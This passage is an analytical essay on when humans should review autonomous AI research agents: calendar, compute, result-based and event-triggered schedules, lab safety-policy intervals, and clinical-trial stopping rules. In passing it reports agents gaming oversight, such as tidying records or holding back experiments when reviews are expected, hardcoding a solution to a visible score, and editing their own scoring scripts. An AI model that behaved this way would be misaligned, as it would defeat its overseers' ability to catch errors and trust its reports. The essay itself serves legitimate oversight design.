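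When both aims matter, the best policy combines fixed and random timing. After each inspection, the firm gets a "holiday" with no inspections. When the holiday ends, the regulator inspects some firms immediately and the rest at random times. A simplified version for the example program would have one day without reviews, followed by a constant chance of review, with an average wait of one more day. A wrong turn would then go unreviewed for 1.25 days on average, compared with one day under the fixed schedule and two under the fully random one.

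Fixed review dates suit agents that go off course by honest mistake. An agent that misreads a score on Monday does so whether the next review is on Tuesday or Thursday, and an unpredictable date would only delay the discovery of the error. The six-day runs that settled within hours seem to have gone wrong in this way.

Surprise matters if agents behave differently when they expect a review. They might tidy up the record or hold back a doubtful experiment until the reviewers have gone. Even then, surprise is less necessary than in restaurant inspections, for two reasons. First, reviewers with complete logs can see what the agents did on every day since the last review, while a restaurant inspector sees the kitchen only on the day of the visit. This helps only if the agents can't alter the logs and the reviewers read the parts that matter. Second, people can keep the schedule from the agents.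 A fixed but secret schedule keeps the short delays of regular reviews, and agents can't predict it until they work it out from the timestamps of earlier reviews.

A team worried about that can draw each gap between reviews uniformly at random from one to three days, which raises the average wait by only 8%, from one day to 1.08. Alternatively, it can keep the direction reviews on fixed dates and add short random checks of the raw logs. A one-hour check costs $200, so checking on a randomly chosen half of all days adds an average of $100 a day, compared with at least $830 a day for making the direction reviews fully random.

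### Reviewing after a set amount of spending

Mechanics decide when to inspect an aircraft based on how much it has flown. Varas and colleagues give the example of the "A check", which American airliners undergo every 400 to 600 flight hours. An aircraft that sits in a hangar for a month needs less attention than one that flies every day.

For a research program, the closest equivalent to flight hours is compute, measured in dollars or GPU-hours. It serves as a proxy for the number of decisions the agents have made. If the example program runs four times as fast, a review after every $20,000 of compute happens every 12 hours without anyone changing the schedule. The interval formula gives the same result if agents go off course at a constant rate per decision. If they go off course mostly because of outside events, the compute budget triggers twice as many reviews as the team needs.

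Software can enforce a budget. Once the agents have spent their $20,000, the cluster can refuse new jobs until a person releases the next amount. A calendar rule is easier to let slip because the agents keep running while the reviewers postpone the meeting. A team can also tell from the blocked jobs when its program needs more review than its reviewers can provide. At four times the original pace, the example program would need 140 hours of review a week and has 60, so the agents would spend much of the week waiting. The waiting is expensive, but the team will notice it sooner than it would notice wasted research.

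The most important steps can use almost no compute, such as choosing the question or rewriting the script that scores the experiments. Conceptual research also uses very little. Three agents writing memos at $10 an hour each would take four weeks to spend $20,000, but they could build a whole argument on a false premise in the first afternoon.

If the price of the agents' language model falls by half, or the agents learn to run smaller experiments, a budget of $20,000 between reviews covers more decisions. A budget in GPU-hours has the same problem when the team moves to faster chips. The team can recalculate the budget after each such change or count experiments instead.

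**Spending can be hard to track.** Billing records may arrive late. With a one-day delay, the example program overshoots its budget by $10,000. If it spends four times as fast, it overshoots by $40,000, twice the budget. Agents may also use a shared cluster that doesn't bill for use, or start jobs under another project's account.

A single large job can also exhaust the budget partway through. For example, agents that have spent $19,000 might launch a $15,000 training run and reach the limit in its first hours. Reviewers then have to chobetween interrupting the run and approving money that is mostly committed. Charging the job's full cost to the budget when the agents request it moves the review to before the run starts, when stopping it costs nothing.

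### A review at each doubling

Reviewing after each fixed amount of compute suits a program of steady size. A program that grows a thousandfold would need either hundreds of reviews or so much compute between reviews that nobody looks at the early work. One alternative is to review whenever total compute use has doubled. The table covers a program from 1,000 to 1,000,000 GPU-hours and counts a final review.

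| When reviews happen | Number of reviews | Longest stretch without review, as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Every 1,000 GPU-hours | 999 | 0.1% |
| Every 100,000 GPU-hours | 10 | 10% |
| At each 25% increase | 31 | about 20% |
| At each doubling | 10 | about 50% |
| At each fourfold increase | 5 | about 75% |

Suppose a research program grows from 1,000 to about one million GPU-hours of total compute, and humans review its direction ten times. If they review it every 100,000 GPU-hours, its total compute has grown a hundredfold before the first review. If they review it each time total compute doubles, they have done six reviews by that point, while its plans are still easy to change. However, the last review in the doubling schedule covers half of all the compute the program has used.

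Whether that is reasonable depends on how quickly the risk falls as a program matures. Suppose a program goes off course once per doubling on average, so that its second 500,000 GPU-hours are as likely to contain a wrong turn as its second 1,000. Suppose also that a GPU-hour costs $2, a review costs $2,000, and all work after a wrong turn is wasted until the next review. Applying the interval formula with the current risk at each point gives an interval of about 1,200 GPU-hours at the start and about 37,000 at the end. The intervals grow only with the square root of the program's size, so the program needs roughly 50 reviews in all.

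The doubling schedule saves about 40 of those reviews, or $80,000, but a wrong turn in the last half of the program then wastes 280,000 GPU-hours on average, or $560,000. Doubling would be the right schedule only if the risk per GPU-hour fell with the square of the program's size. A program ten times larger would have to be a hundred times safer for each hour it ran, and it is hard to see why it would be.

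Scheduling a review each time total compute spent doubles makes more sense early on, when nobody knows how large a program will become. A team could do this until the compute spent between reviews reaches its normal budget, then review each time that amount is spent.

### Many directions at once

The schedules so far assume that the reviewers are judging one program. Often they are instead choosing which of many directions to fund next. Engineers who tune machine-learning models have a method for this called successive halving, which gives every candidate a small budget, drops the worst, gives the survivors more, and repeats. Despite the name, the usual version keeps a third of the candidates each time.

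Take 81 directions, where a full trial of one direction costs 81 units of compute.

| Round | Directions | Units for each | Units spent | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1 | 81 | 27 |
| 2 | 27 | 3 | 81 | 9 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 81 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 27 | 81 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 81 | 81 | |

The total is 405 units. A full trial of all 81 directions would take 81 × 81, or 6,561 units, about sixteen times as much. If the survivors can continue from where they stopped instead of starting again each round, the total falls to 297.

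Every round costs the same, so the cuts come at regular times. If a unit costs $100, the example program reaches a cut every 19 hours and finishes in about four days, whereas running 81 full trials would take 66 days. The last round may take longer than 19 hours, since 40 agents probably couldn't all work usefully on one direction.

The four cuts require 120 judgments, 81 of them at the first. At 20 minutes each, the first cut would take 27 hours of the reviewers' week. A numerical score could make that cut instead, leaving the reviewers to judge only the 27 directions that survive it. The reviewers would then never see the other two thirds of the ideas, and any flaw in the score would affect which ideas those are.

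The good directions this method drops are mainly slow starters. Suppose the best direction looks no better than average until it has received nine units. It has a one-in-three chance of surviving each of the first two cuts, so the method drops it eight times in nine. The team could instead pick 15 of the 81 directions at random and start each with nine units, then keep five for 27 units each and finish one with 81. That uses 351 units, less than before, and gives the slow starter a 15-in-81 chance, or about 19%, of being picked and receiving enough units to show its quality. But if the best direction is a fast starter, its chances drop from near certainty to the same 19%.

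The choice depends on how often good research looks bad at first, and the evidence suggests this is common. HHMI-funded biologists looked no more productive than the others for three years. In the ten-week run on the image-recognition model, seven experiments in a row failed just before a stretch in which six of ten succeeded. If a direction's first budget had covered only those seven experiments, reviewers could easily have cut it.

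As a hedge, the team can split the compute, using most of it for the 81-direction version and reserving some places in the later rounds for directions that a reviewer finds promising despite their scores. Another hedge is to base the first budget on the smallest informative experiment for each direction and exclude any direction that can't produce an informative result with one unit of compute. Those directions need their own dates or budgets.

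### How AI companies have used these clocks

AI companies have put similar review schedules into their safety policies. In these risk assessments, reviewers judge whether a model has become dangerous and whether the safeguards are strong enough, not whether a line of research is worth continuing. Still, these policies are among the few cases in which organizations have set a compute interval for reviewing AI development and tried to keep to it.

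Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required tests for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute and also every three months. Effective compute is the computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, set the intervals at a sixfold increase and three months of progress in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model.

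Each company needed to schedule reviews by both compute and calendar time because models can become more capable in two ways. One is training a larger model, which takes much more compute. Capability tends to rise by similar steps each time compute is multiplied by the same amount, so a multiple of compute is a natural unit here, though a poor one for research direction. The other is finding better ways to use an existing model, with new tools or a little extra training. This can take very little compute, so only reviews scheduled by calendar time would catch it.

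Anthropic had problems with both its calendar and compute schedules within a year, according to its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). The company finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It judged that the delay had improved the tests because its teams had more time to draw out what the model could do. It then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. A deadline ensures that a review happens, but people under pressure can meet it by doing the review badly.

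Scheduling by compute had a subtler problem. The policy also called for a safety buffer, so that tests would give warning a factor of six in effective compute before a model reached a dangerous level. Testing at every fourfold increase would then leave some room to spare. But Anthropic found that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish such a buffer, and that it could not confidently predict one with its techniques. It relied on observation and rough forecasts instead. A compute interval is only as reliable as the evidence that nothing important will change within it, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists sudden changes with scale among the limits of its own analysis.

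The two companies have since changed their approach. In a 2025 revision of its framework, Google DeepMind dropped the fixed intervals and said it intends to test its most powerful models regularly, along with any that might show an exceptional jump in capability. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and now publishes Risk Reports, which assess its models, the threats they pose and its safeguards together. The reports are due every three to six months, according to AINews' *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports*. In May, Anthropic refined how it revises its view of an individual model between reports.

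The consequences of a bad result have changed too. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under the original policy, Anthropic committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next danger level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it remains free to pause. The lesson for anyone copying these schedules is to settle in advance what a review can stop, because holding reviews on schedule is little use if the reviewers have no agreed power to act.

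OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes two holds on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks. Neither hold, as of August 2026, was scheduled by calendar time or compute spent. The company stopped this training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while it tightened the security of its research environments and extended its monitoring. It also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run with no end date. It planned to train and evaluate at smaller scale first, to check its safeguards and gather more evidence that the models behaved as intended.

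The second hold is a form of prior approval. It covers the case that a compute budget handles worst, a single job large enough to use up the budget many times over. A hold that ended on a set date would have let the run go ahead whether or not the evidence was ready. Requiring evidence has a weakness too, because the company that wants to run the training also decides when the evidence is good enough.

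## Scheduling reviews by results

OpenAI held back its largest training run until it had more evidence, basing the decision on results instead of a date or a sum of money. A team can schedule its direction reviews the same way, holding them after a set number of experiments, at a milestone it named in advance, or when progress stalls or jumps.

### After a set number of experiments

The example program finishes 320 experiments a day, so reviewing it after every 640 experiments matches the calculated two-day interval. A result is any finished experiment, including those that fail or crash. If only successes counted, a program with many failures would be reviewed less often than one with few. The software that runs the jobs counts the results, and the reviewers make the same kinds of decisions as in a review scheduled by date.

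If a team reviews after a set number of experiments, cheaper models don't increase the number of experiments between reviews, as they would under a compute budget. But agents can run the same work as one large experiment or ten small ones, and a count treats parallel and sequential work alike. If each of 40 agents finishes eight experiments a day, the program reaches 640 experiments in two days, and the longest chain in which each experiment relies on the one before is 16. If the team doubles the number of agents, the program reaches 640 in one day, but the longest chain is only eight. A team that worries mainly about mistakes spreading through later work could instead review when a chain reaches a set length.

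Some researchers already use iteration counts to decide when to end runs. In *Agentic-imodels* (2026), a coding agent invented and tested new models in a loop. The researchers told it not to pause to ask whether to continue, and software restarted it whenever it stopped. They ended each run themselves, typically after 50 to 200 iterations.

### At a milestone

A milestone is a result the team describes before the program starts, such as reproducing a published finding or beating an existing method by two points on data the agents have never seen. The reviewers decide whether the program has reached it and whether to start the next stage, which usually costs more.

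The agents shouldn't declare a milestone reached themselves, because they may meet its stated criteria without achieving its purpose. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), one of two agents hardcoded its solution to fit a visible score in all three of its runs. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), a separate evaluator measured every outcome, and the agents could only read the measurements. That works if software can measure the milestone, but a person has to judge a milestone such as an explanation of why a method works.

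Milestones also come at irregular times. Random reviews have the same problem, but they are as likely to reach a failing program as a healthy one, while milestone reviews come soonest to the programs that are doing well.

### When progress stalls or jumps

*MAGNET* (2026) describes a system that builds specialized models automatically and stops when the gain in score from one version to the next has stayed below a threshold for a set number of versions in a row. A team can have software apply the same rule to trigger a review, in which the reviewers decide whether the line of work is exhausted, needs a different approach or has stalled by chance.

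Even a healthy program will often have streaks of failures by chance if it runs many experiments. Suppose one experiment in ten improves the score of a healthy program. The chance that 29 given experiments all fail is just under 5%, but the software checks for a streak after every experiment, so a threshold of 29 failures in a row would give the example program about three false alarms every two days. Reducing false alarms to about one a month requires a threshold of 66 failures in a row. The example program runs that many experiments in about five hours. At one or two experiments a day, the pace of the ten-week run that stalled twice, it would take at least a month.

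The threshold may also need to change as a program matures, because improvements tend to become rarer and agents may get worse at choosing what to try. In *Rehearse*, Ji and Ding (2026) gave an AI judge pairs of proposed code changes, only one of which had improved the score. The judge picked the right change 79.5% of the time when it reached a consistent verdict, but it became substantially worse late in the loop. Ji and Ding then had agents propose several ideas, compare them with similar past attempts and run only the most promising. This gave better final results for the same number of training runs on all three tasks they tried. Reviewers who find a stalled program can therefore change how the agents choose experiments before giving up on the question.

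A jump is a gain much larger than the program's record would suggest. It may be a discovery, a bug or a leak of test answers into the training data. The reviewers decide whether the agents may build on it, and will usually want the result repeated on fresh data first. The threshold for a jump also depends on the number of experiments. Suppose the agents test 320 equally good variants a day, and chance varies scores with a standard deviation of one point. At least one variant will score at least three points above its true quality on about a third of days, and at least four points above on about one day in a hundred.

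Like compute budgets, all of these triggers can fail to prompt a review. A program that finishes no experiments adds nothing to a count, reaches no milestone and gives a stall rule nothing to compare. The sequential test that Abraham Wald published in 1945 has the same problem. The tester keeps collecting data until the evidence favors one of two hypotheses. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* points out that the test may never end if the truth lies between them.

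Every trigger based on results therefore needs a time limit as well. The example team could review after 640 experiments or three days, whichever comes first.

### Research with a clear score

Results are easiest to use as triggers for review when a program has a numerical score. The best-known example is autoresearch, a small project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. According to the *karpathy/autoresearch Reference Guide* (2026), the project has three important files. A person writes the instructions in the first. The agent edits only the second, which trains a small language model, while the third prepares the data and stays fixed so that experiments remain comparable.

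The agent then repeats a short loop:

1. Change the training code.
2. Train the model for exactly five minutes.
3. Measure how well the model predicts text held back from training.
4. Keep the change if the score improved, and otherwise discard it.

Garry's List's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* explains that the fixed time makes very different changes comparable, because a new design and a new learning rate each get five minutes and the same test. A single graphics processor can run up to 288 of these experiments a day, nearly as many as the 40 agents in the example.

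The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research* reports that an agent working for one night found adjustments to a training setup that Karpathy had missed in months of tuning it by hand. He concluded that researchers should take themselves out of such loops, at least where objective metrics exist, saying "You can't be there to prompt the next thing." He also thinks that researchers at the major AI companies trust their intuition too much.

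This is good advice for individual experiments. A person who inspected the 140th five-minute run would add little to what the score already shows, and the agent would lose time waiting. But a change that helps a model learn quickly in five minutes may make it worse after five days of training. Similarly, the result from Anthropic's 800-hour project did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. People who leave the loop still need to come back and check whether the score is worth improving.

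*MAGNET* gives another reason to do so. Its system uses one set of test examples to diagnose errors, choose between versions and decide when to stop. If this reuse contaminates the set, the score can keep rising after real progress has ended, so a stall rule based on it will trigger too late or not at all. *MAGNET* recommends a separate test set for final reporting. A team could also score the current best version on a separate set at each direction review, and treat a growing gap between the two scores as a reason to redirect the program.

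### Research without one

Karpathy doesn't expect the same gains in work that is harder to measure. Advocates of human-guided research go further, arguing that people have to judge the path of exploratory work as well as its output. When agents work toward a defined end, anyone can test whether they have reached it and often measure how far away they are. In exploratory work, no fixed signal shows that a program is off course, and the best route may first make things look worse. The work also branches, so someone has to compare the branches and decide which to keep.

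Critics object that agents with good judgment would not need this supervision, and that research often succeeds by departing from its original goal. Advocates reply that even excellent researchers approach problems differently, and that nobody would hire a researcher and then offer no guidance for a year. Nobody seems to have tested these claims by running the same exploratory program with and without human guidance along the way.

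In both positions, the case for leaving agents alone depends on having a good measure of success, so they conflict less than they seem to. They differ mainly on how much research has such a measure. A single program can also contain both kinds of work, because choosing the question and the score is exploratory even when everything that follows is a loop.

A team without a score can schedule reviews by its agents' decisions instead. In the Kirgis study, the detector agent rejected six approaches. If the third rejection had triggered a review, the reviewers would have met before the agent ran out of ideas, and they could have focused on whether its tests were strong enough to reject an approach. This trigger works only if agents log each approach they abandon, so reviewers should check some of the raw logs for unrecorded rejections.

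### What clinical trials learned about looking repeatedly

Reviewing a program after every batch of results creates a statistical problem that medical researchers have studied for decades. In a clinical trial, doctors compare two treatments on a growing number of patients. They call a difference significant at the 5% level if one at least that large would occur no more than 5% of the time when the treatments are equally good. The 5% limit applies to a single test. If they test every few months and stop at the first significant difference, the probability of finding one between equally good treatments rises above 5%.

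Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated the size of this effect in 1969. With five equally spaced looks at the 5% level, the chance of a false positive is about 14%, and with ten it is about 19%. Five tests on separate data would give a higher chance, 23%, because repeated looks share the data from earlier looks. If a team tested 100 useless changes with five looks each, about 14 would appear to make a difference, for better or worse, instead of the five expected with one look each.

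Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, proposed a simple remedy in which the organizers decide in advance how many times they will look at the results and use the same stricter threshold each time.

| Number of looks | Chance of a false positive, testing at 5% each time | Pocock's threshold for each look |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.94% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.58% |
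| 10 | 19% | 1.06% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |

Pocock illustrated it with a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. After 25 patients, tumors had shrunk in 45% of one group and 21% of the other. After 76 patients, the rates were almost equal, at 47% and 45%. At the fifth and last look, after 126 patients, they were 53% and 34%. That difference passes an ordinary 5% test but not the 1.58% threshold, so he called the result interesting but inconclusive.

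O'Brien and Fleming set stricter thresholds at the start, when results vary most. *Sequential methods and trial protocols* lists their thresholds for five looks as 0.0005%, 0.13%, 0.85%, 2.28% and 4.17%. An early difference must be overwhelming to stop the trial, and the final test is almost as lenient as it would be with no earlier looks.

Both methods assume a fixed number of evenly spaced looks, which is hard to keep to in practice. Lan and DeMets removed that restriction by treating the 5% as a budget to spend as information arrives. Let t be the share of the planned information that the trial has gathered, such as the share of patients with a known outcome. One of their rules, which Stallard, Todd and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs*, give as an approximation to Pocock's method, allows a total false-positive risk by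 that point of

5% × ln(1 + (e − 1) × t).

Halfway through the trial, one formula has released 3.1 of the five percentage points of allowed false-positive risk. An approximation to O'Brien and Fleming's method has released about 0.6. The organizers can review the results when 48% or 53% of the information is in, instead of exactly half, and the formula adjusts the threshold. If patients join slowly, the reviews happen later but at the same share of the information.

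*Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) describes a Brazilian stroke trial that used this approach. The investigators planned to analyze the results after 25%, 50% and 75% of 690 patients had completed follow-up. At the first analysis, the benefit of mechanically removing the clot had passed the strict threshold, so they stopped enrollment.

Pocock also calculated how much extra looks at the data help. To detect a difference of half a standard deviation with 90% reliability, a trial with one test at the end needs 168 patients. With five looks, it needs about 200 at most, but only 115 on average if the difference is real. If the organizers test after every pair of patients, the maximum rises to 242 and the average is 117. Adding looks at one comparison beyond about five gains almost nothing.

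### Deciding after each batch whether to drop a direction

Stopping a direction early because it seems to work raises the risk of a false success. Reviews that can only end a direction don't raise that risk, as Ciolino and colleagues point out, but they can raise the risk of abandoning a good one. A hypothetical example shows how much these risks depend on the stopping rule.

Agents in the example program have a new training method they hope will add one point to the score. They plan 60 comparisons, each with one run of the new method and one of the old. The difference in score varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The team will accept the method if the average gain over all 60 comparisons is at least 0.61 points, which corresponds to the usual significance test. If the true gain is one point, the method has a 90% chance of passing. A reviewer checks the results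 after every ten comparisons.

After 30 comparisons the average gain is 0.3 points, so the remaining 30 must average at least 0.91 to bring the overall average to 0.61. If the true gain is 0.3, as the results so far suggest, the chance of that is 8%. If it is one point, as the agents originally hoped, the chance is 58%. A reviewer who drops any direction with less than a 20% chance of success would drop this one if they assumed a true gain of 0.3 but keep it if they assumed one point.

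*Futility Monitoring in Clinical Trials* (Ortega-Villa, Grieco and colleagues, 2025) shows that projecting the originally hoped-for effect is safer than projecting the current trend. If a trial is reviewed six times and stopped when its projected chance of success falls below 20%, projecting the current trend raises the chance of missing a real effect from 10% to 30.6%. Projecting the hoped-for effect keeps that chance at 12.5% or less, regardless of the number of reviews.

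The difference has mattered in practice. In March 2011, monitors recommended that a lung cancer trial called LUME-Lung 2 stop enrolling patients because, on the current trend, it had a 10% chance of success. Under the trial's original assumption, the estimate would have been about 62%. When researchers analyzed the data the following year, the drug showed a statistically significant benefit. The projection wasn't the only reason the forecast and the result differed, because the monitors had used the investigators' own assessments of patients, while the final analysis used a central review.

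A simpler rule is to drop a direction only when the results exclude the hoped-for gain. *Designs for clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes* attributes a version of this rule to Freidlin and colleagues, who put the loss of reliability at about one percentage point. After 30 comparisons, the 95% interval around the average of 0.3 runs from −0.56 to 1.16. This includes the hoped-for gain of one point, so the reviewer continues. If the average stays at 0.3, the upper end of the interval falls to 1.04 after 40 comparisons and 0.97 after 50, so the reviewer drops the direction at 50.

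Continuing through the last 30 comparisons takes 60 experiments and keeps the whole program busy for four and a half hours. The experiments cost about $1,900, slightly less than one direction review. The calculation would favor stopping sooner if each comparison were a $10,000 training run, though the team would then have more reason to ask whether the hoped-for gain was realistic.

The analogy with trials works here because the agents test one fixed method against one fixed alternative, which most automated research does not do. Patients in a trial receive the same treatment from the first to the last, so their results accumulate as evidence about one question. An agent in an autoresearch loop changes the code after every run, so 288 runs may test 288 different ideas. A reviewer can't learn from the overall score whether any one of them works, however often they check it. To find out, the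 team has to choose the ideas that matter and rerun them unchanged.

Lan and DeMets's method also requires that the timing of the looks not depend on the results, as Stallard and colleagues note. Stall and jump triggers break this condition because they start a review when the results look unusual. The thresholds in the table therefore don't protect a team that adopts a method at a review triggered by a jump. The team needs to test the method again on data that wasn't used in the trigger.

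The share of information can be calculated only against a planned total. A team can set a total for each direction, such as the 60 comparisons above, but not for an open-ended program as a whole. A wrong decision is also often easier to correct in research than in medicine. If reviewers drop a direction by mistake, its code and results are still there, and they can restart it by running more experiments, as long as someone remembers to reconsider it.

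Hiding interim results, a practice from clinical trials, suits automated research better than medicine. Pocock warned that doctors who see interim results may lose interest, leave the trial or treat patients differently, and he suggested that only a small committee see the details. Hiding results from doctors is awkward, but a team can easily run the final comparison where the agents can't see its results. The agents then can't tune their method to the test that determines whether it continues.

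## Calling a review after a warning event and adjusting the interval

When reviews are scheduled by date or number of experiments, reviewers won't return early if a program goes off course an hour after a review. Teams can call an early review after a warning event, a single occurrence that makes a direction review worth considering at once, such as an agent rewriting the script that scores its own experiments. What reviewers find at each review can also help a team decide whether to meet more or less often.

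### Events that should call a review

A request for an irreversible step is the easiest event to notice, because the agents already have to wait for a person to approve it. That person usually decides only whether to allow the step. But an agent that asks to publish has concluded that the research question is settled, so this is also a good time to consider whether it was the right question.

A changed goal or metric is harder to notice, because the program can still appear to work afterward. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes scoring code that first counted only exact matches as correct and later also accepted answers with a similar meaning. The code still passed its tests, but the score no longer measured the same thing. In another example, the written requirements didn't specify how to score unanswered questions, which could change which model ranked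 first.

A surprising result may be a jump or stall in the score, which software can detect, or an ordinary-looking gain with an odd cause. Sun and colleagues describe a research task in which a score rose because the training data included validation examples. In another, a new optimizer beat the old one, but their search budgets were unequal, so nobody could credit the gain to the optimizer alone.

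Unusual spending can be a sign that agents are stuck. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that some developers noticed a coding agent losing track of its task through indirect cues, such as an abnormally long run, rather than by watching it closely. The example program spends about $417 an hour, so a team could ask for an alert whenever hourly spending falls below half or rises above twice that amount.

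A new capability can come from outside the program, as when the team gives the agents a better model or access to the internet. The rate at which the research used to go off course may then no longer apply. A new capability can also come from the research itself. If a model trained by the program turns out to be good at breaking into computers, the people responsible may not want to continue with the same safeguards, or at all.

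The last kind of event is an action outside the agreed scope, such as using another team's data or starting work on a different question. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported that individually acceptable steps can add up to an outcome nobody would approve. The company now monitors whole sequences of actions as well as single ones.

*Agent-Native Applications* describes two ways to call for human review. The people who set up the system can list actions that always need review, and software then enforces the list. An agent can also ask for a human when its instructions are ambiguous and it might otherwise put a lot of effort into the wrong path.

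A third route is a separate monitor. Sun and colleagues added one to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to prompt it to check for problems when a plan left an important choice open, when the agent changed the plan, and when it was about to draw a conclusion. In five research tasks adapted from real problems, Codex disclosed the main problem every time with the monitor and never without it. In one task, the plan listed accuracy and recall as metrics but didn't specify which mattered more, and with the monitor Codex asked the user. The researchers chose the five tasks as demonstrations, so the results don't give a detection rate.

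### Acting on a schedule or on a threshold

Engineers who design automatic controllers have studied the same choice. A thermostat reads the temperature all the time but acts only when the room has drifted too far from the target. A controller could instead correct the temperature at fixed times, however far it has drifted.

*Comparison of Periodic and Event Based Sampling for First-Order Stochastic Systems* (Åström and Bernhardsson, 1999) calculates the difference for a very simple case, a quantity that drifts at random and is as likely to go up as down. Each correction returns x, the quantity's distance from its target, to zero. The units are chosen so that the average of x² then grows by one per hour.

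If a correction comes every h hours, the average of x² rises from 0 to h between corrections, so its average over time is h/2. If a correction comes whenever x reaches d or −d, x takes d² hours on average to get there, and the average of x² over time is d²/6.

For a fair comparison, both methods should make equally many corrections, so d² = h. The error is then

h/6 with the threshold, and h/2 with the schedule.

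Acting on the threshold therefore gives a third of the error variance of scheduled corrections, or the same error with a third as many corrections. Scheduled corrections do worse because many arrive when x is near zero and others arrive long after it has drifted away. The threshold's advantage was larger, about 4.7 times, over a conventional controller that applies a steady push between measurements. *On minimum-variance event-triggered control* (2017) later proved that, for one drifting quantity, no other event-based rule with the same average rate can beat the threshold.

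In the model of wrong turns behind the two-day interval, a perfect alarm would be worth even more. It would trigger one review per wrong turn, or one every ten days, at an average cost of $200 a day, compared with $2,000 a day for the best fixed schedule.

The advantage is smaller in real programs than in this simple case. One reason is that a program's question, data, method and metric can each drift. *On Event-Based Sampling for LQG-Optimal Control* (Thelander Andrén, Bernhardsson and colleagues, 2017) extended the calculation to drift in n independent directions. The best event-based rule still always beat the schedule, but when every direction drifts equally and matters equally, the schedule's error is only 1 + 2/n times as large. With ten such directions, it is 1.2 times as large, compared with 3 times for a single direction.

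A program also has many agents. In *Time- versus event-triggered consensus of a single-integrator multi-agent system*, Meister, Aurzada and colleagues (2023) studied a group of agents that drift at random while trying to stay in agreement. Each agent watches only its own drift, and when any one crosses the threshold, the whole group resets. Beyond a certain number of agents, a fixed schedule gives a smaller error than this rule.

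The reason is that in a large group some agent always crosses soon, at a quite predictable time, and its crossing reveals little about how far the others have drifted. The reviews end up close to a schedule but with uneven gaps, which are worse than even ones for the same reason that a weekend without reviews is harmful. A program in which any of 40 agents can call a review because its own results look odd may have the same problem, although the proof doesn't show whether 40 is too many.

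All these results also assume that somebody can measure the deviation continuously, or at least much more often than they correct it. But finding out how far a research program is from the right direction takes a direction review, and the trigger is supposed to reduce the number of those reviews. A team has to watch signs that are easier to check instead, and those signs produce false alarms.

### How many alarms are real

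Suppose software inspects each of the example program's 320 daily experiments for warning signs. It raises an alarm on 90% of the experiments that really contain a warning event and, by mistake, on 1% of the others. A real event happens once in ten days, which matches an off-course rate of 0.1 per day. In ten days the program finishes 3,200 experiments, so the software raises on average

1 × 0.9 = 0.9 real alarms and 3,199 × 0.01 = 32 false ones.

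Although the detector classifies 99% of experiments correctly, only about 3% of its alarms (0.9 / 32.9) are real, because ordinary experiments far outnumber real events.

Designers of software that detects break-ins on computer networks face the same difficulty. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, showed that, under reasonable assumptions, the false-alarm rate limits such a system more than its ability to recognize an attack does. In an earlier version, Axelsson (1999) put the false-alarm rate a useful system needs at about 1 in 100,000. The example program can tolerate a higher rate, because it has fewer experiments per real event than a network has ordinary activities per attack.

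| False alarms per ordinary experiment | False alarms in ten days | Share of alarms that are real | Reviewer hours a week if every alarm called a ten-hour review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 160 | 0.6% | 1,126 |
| 1% | 32 | 3% | 230 |
| 0.1% | 3.2 | 22% | 29 |
| 0.01% | 0.3 | 74% | 9 |

The team has 60 hours a week, so at a 1% rate it can't hold a direction review after every alarm. Instead, one person can spend 15 minutes on each alarm and call a review only if the problem seems real. At about 23 alarms a week, these checks would take just under six hours.

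That first look is probably worth its cost. With reviews every two days, a wrong turn continues for one day on average before a review, which wastes $10,000. If 2.7% of alarms are real, looking into one saves about $274 on average and costs $50. A full review of every alarm, at $2,000 each, would not be worthwhile. The calculation assumes the person recognizes a real problem in 15 minutes. If they recognized only one in six, the saving would fall to about $46, slightly less than the look costs, and they might as well ignore the alarms.

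*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) judges an alert system by whether engineers learn to ignore its messages. Someone who has dismissed 36 alarms in a row will probably look less carefully at the next one.

A team can raise the share of alarms that are real by adding a second check. Suppose an AI system reads each alarm before a person does, and passes on 90% of the real ones and 5% of the false ones. Over ten days, people would see about 0.8 real alarms and 1.6 false ones, so a third would be real. This works only if the second check makes different mistakes from the first. If both flag the same harmless pattern, those false alarms will still reach people.

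It often helps more to watch something that rarely changes. Suppose agents edit the scoring script five times in ten days, and one of those edits is the real event. A rule that raises an alarm at every edit needs no judgment, never misses a real event, and is right one time in five. Reviewers get three or four alarms a week. Requests for irreversible steps, new tools and access to other teams' accounts are also rare enough for this kind of rule. It wouldn't work for surprising results, because every experiment has a result and would raise an alarm.

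The assumed 90% detection rate is optimistic for events that can be identified only by judgment. Sun and colleagues tested eight AI models on 100 real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had decided. Each model saw the record up to that objection and had to point out the decision and the evidence for it. The models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of sessions when they read the raw record, and in 37% to 61% when software first organized it into linked groups of related actions.

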